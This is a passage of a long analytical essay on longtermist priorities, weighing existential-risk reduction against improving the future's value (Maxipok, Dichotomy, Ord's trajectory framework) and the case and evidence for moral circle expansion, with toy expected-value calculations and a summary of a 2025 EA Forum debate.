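AI can also raise existential risk while remaining under human control. Convincing fakes could spread so widely that people no longer agree on basic facts, which would make it harder to coordinate in a pandemic or an international crisis. Cyberattacks that use AI could make war more likely, for instance if a government found intruders in its missile-warning network and couldn't tell whether they were spying or preparing a strike. In the toy model, if cyberattacks raised the chance of war by two percentage points, existential risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points, which equals Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.

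Ord raised a similar concern about biology in 2024. Techniques that once required leading scientists were already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Language models could speed this up. The more people who can make a dangerous pathogen, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. He also worried that competition between the largest technology companies would push AI developers into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop.

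Some present-day trends could turn into existential catastrophes on their own. AI, for example, could be a risk as well as a risk factor, because automation might go so far that people can no longer take important decisions back from machines, or control of AI might give a small group permanent power.

The effects of work on current AI are easier to measure than those of most indirect work because the harms already happen. A security team can count how many attacks succeed before and after a change. The argument is weakest in linking such results to existential risk. A tool that stops fraudsters from faking a relative's voice may do nothing to help two governments understand each other during a nuclear alert.

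### The telephone and the altruist of 1800

Another argument for indirect work is that people in the past would have chosen their targets badly. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. Drawing telephone designs would make no sense, because he knows almost nothing about how a telephone could work. He would do better to become a teacher or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the invention to people who know more.

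Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory or computation and very little of modern biology or economics. If he tried to pick a specific problem that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly pick the wrong one. He might still guess that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help people cooperate would be important. Tomasik doubts that people today can do much better at picking specific targets more than a few decades ahead.

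Beckstead used his example for a narrower purpose, in a discussion of whether a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome should dominate every decision. He wanted to show that someone who cared about such outcomes might simply help humanity survive and flourish. He gave three conditions for the telephone story to work: future people will want the telephone, they will be vastly better at making one, and there is not yet a very effective way to work on it directly.

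Ord replies that most of today's risk comes from recent technologies that people can now target, which implies that existential risk fails the last condition. People can already, for example, build disease surveillance and negotiate limits on weapons. A second difference, which seems to me at least as important, is that later generations can't prevent an extinction that has already happened, whereas somebody could still invent the telephone in 1876 if nobody had in 1600.

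But people can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing how it would cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons existed for 38 years before scientists suggested that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. AI has changed even faster. Ord's book focused on AI agents that pursue their own goals. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, and Ord said the scenario no longer applied directly. Developers have since turned language models into agents. Worrying about AI remained sensible throughout, but a project built around one detailed scenario could have become obsolete within a few years.

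Direct work doesn't have to depend on such details. In his talk, Ord recommends metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, and cleaner indoor air. Both would help against pathogens that nobody has seen before, so a donor who can't predict the next pandemic can still fund direct work rather than schools. This weakens the historical argument considerably, at least for dangers that people can already name in general terms.

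The historical evidence for broad work is also weaker than these examples suggest. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, imagines an Englishman in 1500 studying the Devil and the Apocalypse to prevent the end of the world. Branwen thinks the man would have done better to contribute to economic growth or science, which eventually produced vaccines and rockets. But they also produced nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. On Ord's estimates, natural risks are a tiny part of the total, so the same progress created nearly all the existential risk that people now face.

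Tomasik leaves technology and economic growth off his list for this reason. He discusses four broad goals from Beckstead's talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013): better coordination, better motives, more capable individuals and better access to information. Tomasik agrees with the first two but doubts the others, because capable and well-informed people can also do more damage. The historical argument therefore supports, at most, promoting peace, cooperation and wisdom. Even for these goals, it compares targeted projects that fail with broad projects that are assumed to succeed, although the peace societies of nineteenth-century Europe did not prevent war in 1914.

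The disagreement is partly about how far ahead people can see. Tomasik accepts that someone who can identify the right area with reasonable precision could have an unusually large effect. Ord favours building knowledge and capacity over direct work when a threat is still distant. An engineered pandemic in the next decade is close enough for both to see a case for direct work, but for a technology that nobody will invent until 2090, they would probably both choose something closer to teaching.

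### Measuring and ranking the factors

Sarah Weiler and her co-authors published a critique of Ord's chapter on the risk landscape in June 2022. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, the accompanying list of objections, says he gives no way to measure how important risk factors are or how easily people could change them. It asks how anyone can estimate a causal effect with little or no precedent, and how to allow for correlations between factors. It also questions whether "stressors for humanity" are as easy to identify as Ord thinks.

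The complaint about measurement is largely correct. Public health researchers can compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but existential risk researchers have only one world to study, and it has never had an existential catastrophe. Ord admits that precision is impossible and invites readers to start from their own estimate of total risk. His method defines the question precisely, but his answer of a tenth is still a judgement.

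Much the same is true of his figures for AI and engineered pandemics, though. A donor who rejects the estimate for war because nobody measured it should be equally suspicious of the estimates behind direct work. War may even be slightly easier to study, because historians can count wars and near misses, and researchers can check forecasts of conflict against what happened. But they can't observe how much a great-power war changes existential risk.

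Rough estimates can still support some rankings. Ord infers from humanity's survival through about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards that natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century, or 0.05 points. If he has overestimated war's contribution by a factor of ten, war still adds 0.17 points, more than all natural risks combined. It is much less certain whether war is a larger factor than climate change, because an overestimate by a factor of three would put war's contribution below 0.6 points, well inside his range for climate.

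Weiler and her co-authors suggest that when uncertainty is this high, it might be better to rely less on prediction and focus on resilience, such as the ability to feed survivors and rebuild after a disaster. This avoids some guesswork, since stored food is useful after many kinds of disaster. But resilience of this kind would do little against unaligned AI, which makes up about 60% of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. So a donor still needs to judge which risks are large before deciding that resilience is the best use of the money.

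They also suggest spending more on research into how particular interventions affect risk. For war, that would mean studying whether rivalry makes countries more careless with dangerous technology. There is some evidence that it does. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons for years after it signed the treaty that banned them. Ord's estimate depends on this kind of behaviour, but one example is not enough to tell whether the gap is one percentage point or ten.

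## The case for aiming at more than survival

People who fund diplomacy and people who fund pandemic defences use different methods, but both may be trying only to raise P, the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Other longtermists also want to raise K, the value of the future if humanity does avoid it.

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up wellbeing across all lives. Ten years later, Beckstead argued that smaller events might also permanently change the course of civilisation, and that people who care about the far future should look for these trajectory changes too. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread across the whole range. In *Beyond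 Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that likely futures are spread out.

### The area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to compare lasting changes with reductions in risk. He graphs the value humanity achieves at each moment against time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. An action is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. The method works only if people can add up value across time, and it leaves out moral considerations that aren't about value, such as unbreakable rules.

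| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement | Every stage arrives some years earlier, and the end date stays fixed | (final value − present value) × years gained |
| Speed-up | Progress runs permanently faster, and the end date stays fixed | (final value − average value) × duration × fraction of time saved |
| Gain | Every year improves by the same amount | amount × duration |
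| Enhancement | Every year improves by the same percentage | percentage × average value × duration |
| Lower near-term risk | The whole future becomes more likely | percentage rise in the chance of survival × average value × duration |

An enhancement and a reduction in risk both multiply the whole value of the future, so the one with the larger percentage effect adds more value. Advancements, which move all progress forward in time, are much less promising. If humanity would last a million years, a one-year advancement is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and Ord thinks that improvement is much easier to achieve. An advancement could even do harm, because if humanity's end comes from a technology it invents, faster progress may bring that end forward too. Humanity would then lose a year at its present level of value.

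Ord's example of a gain is a permanent improvement in the lives of animals on Earth, which adds the same amount of value each year however large humanity becomes. If civilisation spreads to other planets and an average year becomes a thousand times as valuable, that gain becomes a thousand times less important relative to survival. Animal advocacy would stay as important relative to survival only if it changed how people treat other beings wherever they settle, which would make it an enhancement rather than a gain.

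These values assume that the change would never have happened otherwise. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it earliest probably only brought it forward. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements. Suppose a campaign makes every year 1% better, but a similar campaign would have succeeded 500 years later. In a future of a million years, the earlier success adds only five millionths to the total value, about as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.0004%. Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this objection because nobody can reverse an extinction later. The enhancements most likely to withstand it are improvements to values made shortly before those values become locked in.

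### Why Maxipok needs futures to cluster

MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as a testable claim. In the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall must also be nearly that good at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. This version allows K to matter, but implies that a donor who ignores K will lose very little.

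That would be true under what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, where the difference that human-originating life makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be either near zero or very high, and no action can move the future outside these two clusters. For example, suppose bad futures are worth between 0 and 1 and good ones between 97 and 100. Moving one percentage point of probability from bad futures to good ones adds about 1 to the expected value, while moving that percentage point from the worst good future to the best adds only 0.03. But if good futures ranged from 20 to 100, the second move would add 0.8, and a donor who ignored it could make a large mistake.

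MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to believe Dichotomy, although it looks doubtful at first because a permanent world dictator could presumably create a society anywhere between the worst and the best.

### Convergence on a good society

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

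One argument for convergence, from economics, is that people's selfish wants have diminishing returns, but their wish to do good may not, since saving a second life is as good as saving the first. For example, a person's utility might be U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. This person spends the first million units of wealth on themselves and everything beyond that on moral goods. With a trillion units, they give away 99.9999%, even though they care very little about morality.

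Moral goals are not the only ones with constant returns. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. One person's wish to be the richest has a limit, but if many people share it, they can compete for ever. People who spend almost everything on their ideals may also have bad ideals, and might fill galaxies with temples to their god. At most, the economic argument is a reason to expect that resources will go to whatever people want without limit, whether or not it is good.

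A dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Cultural evolution could in principle push every society towards the same form, but MacAskill and Assadi expect future people to understand these pressures well enough to resist them together.

### An upper limit on value

Futures would also cluster if a moderately good future were close to the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. They would not accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of anything better. One theory that fits this reaction says that a future's value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. If the limit is low enough, most civilisations that survive will end up near it.

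MacAskill himself takes this seriously. In a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he compared such a society with a gamble that had a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times the size. Anyone who counts wellbeing without a limit should value the gamble twice as highly, but he thought choosing it was "problematic". He also found views on which value diminishes very problematic, and called the whole topic "a mess".

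The limit on total value would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that the world isn't already near it, or the far future would have little left to add. A limit also makes today's best choice depend on how happy ancient societies were and whether distant aliens are thriving, because their wellbeing counts towards the total. If the universe already contains a huge number of beings, humanity can change that total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the wellbeing added, so someone who believed in a limit would act much like someone who didn't.

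Suffering raises a harder problem. In one thought experiment, the solar system's resources will support a vast number of beings in agony, and the only alternative is a gamble between ten times as many such beings and a painless end to civilisation. If ten times as many is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (MacAskill and Assadi give the condition as a chance below 10%, which seems to be a slip.) Making a terrible future larger always seems to make it worse, so there is no obvious limit to how bad a future can be, and terrible futures do not cluster near zero in value.

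They could also outweigh everything else. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If the happy society is near the upper limit, filling all those systems with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy society is good. Anyone who thinks that outcome has more than a one in 10^22 chance would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation, which would make Maxipok terrible advice.

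### One use of resources far better than the rest

Even with no limit on value, futures might cluster if the best use of resources were vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the imaginary best product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that makes anything else achieves almost nothing compared with one that makes valorium. Their precise version of this condition requires near-best uses to be, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other likely uses that have positive value.

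It matters that the comparison is between *likely* uses, because people can deliberately make things that are rare among all possible arrangements of matter. General Motors makes cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement is a car. So the fact that almost every possible arrangement has no value doesn't show that valuable ones are unlikely.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's joy. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which suggests a narrower range of pleasure. Even so, pleasure could grow slowly within one kind of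 experience and still differ enormously between kinds.

MacAskill and Assadi also offer a thought experiment in which you choose between a guarantee of ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If you prefer the guarantee, you apparently don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times as good as the best you have had. But people did not evolve for joy. An injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing within minutes, and nothing good can raise that chance as quickly, which may be why intense pain comes more easily than intense joy. Other minds might not have this limitation. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right because nobody has built such minds.

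### Divided resources and divided opinions

Futures need not cluster even if valorium exists, because different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves 30% of what it could. Raising their share to 31% increases K by about 3.3%. If P is 80%, that is worth as much as raising P to about 82.7%. The same reasoning applies if good societies tend to converge but some groups never become good enough. The reasoning is weaker if value has an upper limit, because a modest share of the resources might be enough to reach it, unless the other groups produce things that are actively bad.

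Uncertainty about these theories also counts against Dichotomy. If one theory predicts two sharp clusters of outcomes and another predicts an even spread, averaging them puts some probability on the outcomes in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too simple, because the two theories might differ on how much is at stake. If the best futures are vastly better when Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the decision even if it is unlikely.

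Some ways of putting rival moral theories on a common scale give extra weight to theories on which the best uses are far better than typical ones. But under these methods, an unlikely theory can outweigh a more likely one. If a donor gives a 10% probability to the view that valorium is a thousand times better than typical uses, and 1% to the view that it is a hundred thousand times better, the less likely view contributes ten times as much to the average. A still more extreme and less likely view could contribute even more, and so on without limit. It seems better to reject these methods than to base the decision on the most extreme theory.

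A donor who thinks Dichotomy might be true need not follow Maxipok. Suppose a trajectory project is worth three times as much as a risk project if Dichotomy is false, and nothing if it is true. The trajectory project is then the better choice unless Dichotomy is more than two-thirds likely. But the figure of three is invented, and the case against Dichotomy doesn't show that any real project is that good.

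Defenders of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. But if even global dictatorships eventually fade, extinction is the only permanent catastrophe, and the sensible goal is to keep civilisation going. That goal excludes most AI alignment work, because AI systems that killed every human could still continue a civilisation of human origin. MacAskill and Assadi also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

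They suggest replacing Maxipok with a focus on *grand challenges*, meaning events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. On Ord's risk estimates, nuclear war barely qualifies, because removing its 0.1 percentage points of existential risk would raise the expected value of the future by about 0.12%. All natural risks together are well below the threshold. The threshold measures how much is at stake, so a donor still has to ask how much a project could change the outcome.

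### What defenders of Maxipok can say

MacAskill and Assadi's clearest counterexample is a strong world government that would end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable. Someone who follows Maxipok would form it, even though expected value would fall from 99 to 95 on a scale where a future without catastrophe is worth 100. A defender can reply that this assumes the threat lasts only a century. If the 1% risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 0.99^6, or about 94.1%, chance of surviving six centuries without the government. Expected value without it would then be 94.1, making the government the better choice. Governments might also find a third option, such as an authority that expires unless its members renew it. The example therefore refutes Maxipok as a strict rule, but is little evidence of how often following it leads to the worse choice.

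Bostrom called Maxipok "a prima facie suggestion, rather than a principle of absolute validity" (quoted in Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). A rule of thumb can be worth keeping despite occasional counterexamples if K is so hard to estimate that people who try will make worse mistakes than they would by following the rule. This is probably the best defence of Maxipok for everyday use. It is less convincing when people are about to settle something permanently, such as the constitution of a world government, because ignoring K could do the most harm in those decisions.

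Defenders of Maxipok can also say that it already covers the worst lock-ins, since Ord counts an outcome as an existential catastrophe even if up to about a tenth of the future's value remains. But a lasting loss of 5% or 40% would not count, and a donor who follows Maxipok would have no reason to prevent it.

Widening the definition of existential catastrophe to include those losses would save Maxipok but change what it recommends. Suppose any future worth less than 90% of the best possible one counted as a catastrophe. Pandemics would then probably be a small part of existential risk, and most of it might come from civilisations that survive with mediocre values. A donor following Maxipok would have to fund much the same work on values and institutions that MacAskill and Assadi recommend, but would call it existential risk reduction.

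Ord's test of whether a change would have happened anyway is a stronger reply because it doesn't depend on definitions. Even if futures vary continuously, raising K is hard if most improvements would arrive later without help. The reply is strongest against reforms that future people will want for themselves, such as better medicine, and weakest against changes to how resources are divided between groups, since whoever has the larger share will have little reason to give it up.

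### The debate of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum voted on the statement that, "on the margin", reducing the chance of extinction is better than increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. Tremlett, who organised the debate, defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Of 21 people who showed their votes beside the most upvoted comments, 15 leaned against the statement and six towards it. Commenters may not be typical of voters.

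Even a clear majority against the statement would not have meant that voters rejected Maxipok. Permanent dictatorships count as existential catastrophes, but the debate counted preventing them as work on future value. The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page notes that most AI safety work also counted as work on future value, because AI systems that killed every human might build a civilisation of their own. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), the commenter Jelle Donders leaned against the statement but would have leaned towards it if it had been about existential catastrophe and a thriving future.

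The definition also affected risk estimates. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for total extinction this century at perhaps 1–5%. Another participant put the chance of total extinction far below 1% because he could hardly imagine an AI disaster that left no AI systems behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a global moratorium, partly because he did not think AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

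MacAskill mainly argued that improving the future beyond survival is more neglected than ensuring survival. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He didn't expect them to spend that much, but he took the figure as a sign that funding would come as the dangers became obvious. He saw no similar hidden demand for goals such as using distant star systems well. Tremlett doubted the calculation because officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs. The calculation is a poor estimate of what people would pay to prevent extinction, but MacAskill's argument only requires that demand to be much larger than the demand for good space governance, which seems likely.

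Many supporters of the statement doubted that anyone knows how to improve the future. Nick Laing asked for an example of work from 20 years ago that had aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the best research on improving the future but expected most additional work to be confused. MacAskill answered that work on AI takeover had also looked hopeless a decade earlier, when there were almost no organisations to fund, and that there were now dozens. His example shows that a speculative field can grow and attract capable people, but not that the field has lowered the risk. It may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to remember the speculative fields that grew.

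Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, shared Greaves and Tarsney's worry that changes to values and institutions, unlike extinction, tend to fade. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, but he hadn't thought about it much. Robi Rahman wanted to put survival before improvement because dangerous technologies will be riskiest soon after people invent them. But he recognised that waiting is a problem because advanced AI might settle civilisation's values in the same few years.

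Others questioned whether survival would be good at all. Charlie Harrison worried that people might treat digital minds the way they treat livestock. If K is negative, raising P does harm. At a K of −10, each percentage point added to P lowers expected value by 0.1, whereas raising K from −10 to −9 adds 0.8 if P is 80%. Raising K helps whether the future is good or bad, so a donor who is unsure which it will be has more reason to work on K. But the same donor may also be unsure what would count as an improvement. Tremlett noted that ideals nobody objected to a century ago would probably look bad today, and that preventing extinction has support from a larger number of moral views than any other plan for the future he had seen.

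Improving the future can also mean taking something from other people. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that if utilitarians captured another 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else would have 5% less. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. The objection is strong against projects that try to enlarge one group's share, including that of whoever makes valorium. It is weaker against delaying a permanent settlement or keeping power spread among many groups, both of which MacAskill and Assadi also recommend.

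Several people rejected the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that much existing work does both, and a forum user called jackva complained that few projects predictably do one rather than the other. That complaint fits electoral reform well, but not pandemic defences or animal advocacy.

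## The case for moral circle expansion, and the evidence that it can be done

Animal advocacy, the last of the donor's three proposals, would probably do little to prevent extinction. Longtermists who favour it expect the future to contain enormous numbers of beings who aren't human, and they worry about how the powerful will treat them. Anthis (2018) argued for putting this kind of work first in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, a year after he co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to widen humanity's moral circle. He compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment because alignment was probably effective altruists' most popular way to reduce extinction risk. He held his conclusion tentatively and described most of his reasons as intuitions.

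### Population risks and quality risks

Anthis divides threats to the far future into population risks, which reduce the number of morally relevant individuals who will ever live, and quality risks, which make their lives worse. Extinction is the extreme case of a population risk. The worst quality risks are suffering risks, or s-risks, events that would cause vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far.

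This resembles the division between P and K, but it classifies some outcomes differently. A civilisation that survived but never grew would have a smaller population than it could have had, which lowers K. A permanent dystopia is a loss of quality, but Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe, so preventing one raises P. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) also treats s-risks as a form of existential risk.

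Alignment affects both the size of the future population and the quality of its lives. An unaligned AI system might kill everyone, but it might also create sentient beings to work towards whatever goal it had. Pandemic defences come closer to affecting population alone, because a pandemic that killed every human would leave no civilisation to mistreat anyone. Doubts about the quality of the future therefore weaken the case for pandemic defences even more than the case for alignment.

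### How a promising future could average out to zero

Anthis thinks the expected value of the far future is close to zero. He sees a 5–30% chance that the moral circle never reaches all sentient beings, a range he calls very intuitive. Future people might ignore a program that runs an asteroid mine, for example, because it has no face to show its suffering. Powerful beings have exploited weaker ones throughout history, and future ones might use weaker beings for labour, entertainment, experiments or threats against rivals. Anthis also believes that a given amount of energy could produce suffering that far outweighs the best happiness it could produce.

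An example shows why the last belief matters so much. Suppose a surviving civilisation has an 80% chance of turning out good, an outcome worth 100, and a 20% chance of being cruel to most of the beings in it. Let P, which here is the chance of survival, also be 80%.

| Value of a cruel future | Expected value if humanity survives (K) | Gain from one more percentage point of survival | Gain from moving one point from cruel to good |
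| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| −400 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the bottom row, preventing extinction is worth nothing even though a good future is four times as likely as a cruel one. If cruel futures would be even worse than that row assumes, preventing extinction would be harmful. Most of the disagreement is about the first column, for which nobody has evidence.

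Anthis and Paez test intuitions about weighing happiness against suffering with a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether to create a new world. There is a 99% chance that every life in it will be far better than the happiest human life so far, and a 1% chance that every life will be far worse than the most miserable. Many people would create it. But someone who thinks that even 100 days of bliss couldn't make up for one day of constant torture should refuse, because for them the bad outcome is more than 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, which outweighs its 1% probability. Anthis and Paez add that people who reject this view should still give it some weight, since thoughtful people hold it. That is reasonable, but the choice can then depend on the most extreme view, as it can with the methods that favour valorium.

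Some people are unsure whether the future will be good. 80,000 Hours replies that if civilisation survives, later generations can study the question and decide whether to expand, stay the same size or shrink. Anthis objects that this assumes they will study it, choose well and be able to act on their choice, which is most of what a pessimist doubts. He is right that the argument can't show that the future will be good. It still has some force, because extinction would remove any chance of a cruel civilisation reforming.

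### Which cause is more neglected

The last column of the table assumes that someone can move a percentage point from cruel futures to good ones. Anthis guessed that technical research is generally easier than social change, and he called this the most compelling argument against his own position. Alignment researchers also had a better record by 2018, although they had spent much more. Work explicitly aimed at widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future only began in 2017, with his own institute.

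He put more weight on neglect. In 2018 he knew of one organisation in effective altruism with that explicit aim, while numerous research groups worked on alignment, including some inside AI companies. The comparison changes if it includes animal charities that don't think about the far future. Animal Charity Evaluators' most highly recommended charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, while all alignment work that year cost around $6.6 million. By that count, alignment was slightly more neglected. That has probably changed, since MacAskill said that dozens of organisations were working on AI takeover by 2025.

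Anthis also explains why the neglect would last, which is more useful than the count. People have a selfish interest in AI systems that do what their designers want, but they gain nothing from the welfare of digital workers. As the danger becomes obvious, governments and companies will presumably spend more on alignment, but no similar pressure will lead them to fund work for beings who can't vote, buy or complain. MacAskill made a similar argument about using distant star systems well.

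A neglected field isn't always promising, though. Anthis noted that a talented alignment researcher could easily find a job, and that alignment researchers already had contacts at the companies building AI, which could put their results to use. Someone who wanted to widen the moral circle in 2018 had neither advantage.

### Every sentient being

Anthis and Paez make the ethical argument that all beings capable of good or bad experiences matter at least somewhat, and that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them. Neither claim requires utilitarianism or equal weight for every species, so a reader who thinks a person matters far more than a chicken can accept both. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that longtermism should likewise concern the future of all sentient beings, not only that of humans and their descendants.

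Even today, there are over 100 billion domestic animals, perhaps a trillion or more wild birds and mammals, and possibly over a quintillion insects and other tiny animals, compared with about 8 billion humans. If insects have experiences that matter, they make up almost all of the individuals who matter today.

This means the circle could be widened too far. If a community started sharing its resources with a much larger group that had no claim to them, its original members would become much poorer for no good reason. Anthis and Paez reply that people have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them. But they have to judge these cases by present standards, so they would miss any case where people today are wrong to have stopped caring about something their ancestors valued.

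### A better future or a safer century

Wider moral concern might raise K by improving the future if humanity survives, or raise P by making survival more likely, for instance by making countries less willing to fight each other. The evidence for these two effects differs.

The effect on K is close to common sense, since few people doubt that beings do better when those with power over them care about their interests. If Europeans had given more weight to the interests of Africans, they could have abolished the transatlantic slave trade much sooner. It is far less certain that a campaign today can change how people treat digital minds centuries from now.

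The effect on P through peace has much weaker support. Anthis and Paez cite psychologists who found that people who place humans high above animals also tend to be more hostile to other human groups. Social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, correlates with both attitudes. If changing one attitude changed the other, animal advocacy might reduce hostility between nations. But a general preference for hierarchy could cause both attitudes, in which case people may come to care more about animals without becoming less hostile to foreigners.

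Even on generous assumptions, the effect is small. In the earlier toy model, a campaign that cut the one-in-three chance of war by a relative 1% would lower existential risk by about 0.017 percentage points, and that would be an astonishing result for a campaign about animals. Wider concern might also start wars, since a government that cares about a persecuted minority abroad has a reason to send troops.

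Concern for future people has a more plausible link to P. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) suggest that how much moral standing people give future generations may be pivotal to whether they act against existential risks. Their reason is that moral regard for living people consistently goes along with helping them. Extending this to future people is a hypothesis, though a sensible one. Concern for future generations can lower this century's risks only if it reaches the people now in charge, whereas concern for digital minds can wait until somebody is about to create them.

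### Measuring a moral circle

The historian William Lecky wrote in 1869 that people's "benevolent affections" had gradually taken in a wider circle. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) explains that Singer's circle was a boundary with every being either inside or outside, and that early psychological studies copied this. But concern comes in degrees, and a person may feel some for a drowning wasp without feeling enough to put down a drink and save it.

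*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Respondents place people, animals and other entities in concentric circles around themselves, and score higher the more of them they put near the centre. Anthis and Paez give the approximate order that results, from most concern to least: family and friends, the respondent's own group, revered people, stigmatised people, outsiders, animals that seem highly sentient, the environment, less sentient animals, plants, and villains.

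In *Moral expansiveness*, which covers six studies, Crimston and colleagues also report that people with higher scores were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of their own and their country's interests. They were also more likely to volunteer and more willing to give their lives for others, from human outsiders to animals and plants. Scores predicted these things even after the researchers controlled for established measures such as social responsibility.

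So people do differ in how widely they extend their concern, and the difference is linked to more than their answers about who matters. Volunteering is better evidence of concern than saying one would die for a plant, because it takes time. But even the volunteering studies compare people who already differ, so a donor can't learn from them whether raising someone's score would change that person's behavior.

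The order of concern also doesn't look much like an expanding circle. A post on the EA Forum, *Moral Circle Expansionism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, describes a 2021 study that asked people how obliged they felt to care about various targets. It sorts the answers into rough circles, with close family and friends in the innermost. Dogs share the third circle with strangers from the respondent's own country, and foreigners are in the fourth. Many people, then, feel more obliged to care about some animals than about some humans, and a campaign that increases concern for animals may not increase concern for foreigners.

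### What would count as widening it

*Moral circles* separates the degree of concern from the dimensions along which it varies, such as distance in space, distance in time and difference of species. Someone can be very concerned along one dimension and barely concerned along another. For example, a conservationist might care about an ecosystem 500 years from now but give no thought to the deer that starve in it.

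Anthis and Paez define a community's moral circle as having expanded since an earlier time if a number of entities that used to receive less than full moral consideration now receive more. An expansion in this sense isn't necessarily an improvement. The definition also doesn't account for losses, which are hard to count. If a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100, its moral circle includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals.

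Caring about a being is also different from wanting what is good for it. *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* gives the example of a sadist who wants to make everyone suffer and who, in a sense, has a very large moral circle. The sadist is easy to exclude, because he gives other beings' interests no moral weight. The post's more troubling example is religious fundamentalists who want to impose their morality on everyone, and who may sincerely care about everyone. The post also predicts that the values that spread best will be those that treat life as sacred and seek to expand it as far as possible. If many wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, as several philosophers cited by Anthis and Paez believe, a civilisation with such values could fill new planets with suffering because it respects life.

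*Beyond the Expanding Circle* presents a dilemma about how to define "expanding the circle". If the phrase only means giving moral standing to beings who lacked it, it omits many other kinds of moral progress, such as better institutions or no longer condemning harmless behaviour. If it includes all of them, it covers most of ethics. The narrow meaning is more useful to a donor, who can at least check whether a campaign achieved it. But it can't support the argument that widening the circle is enough to make the future good.

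### What people believe and what they eat

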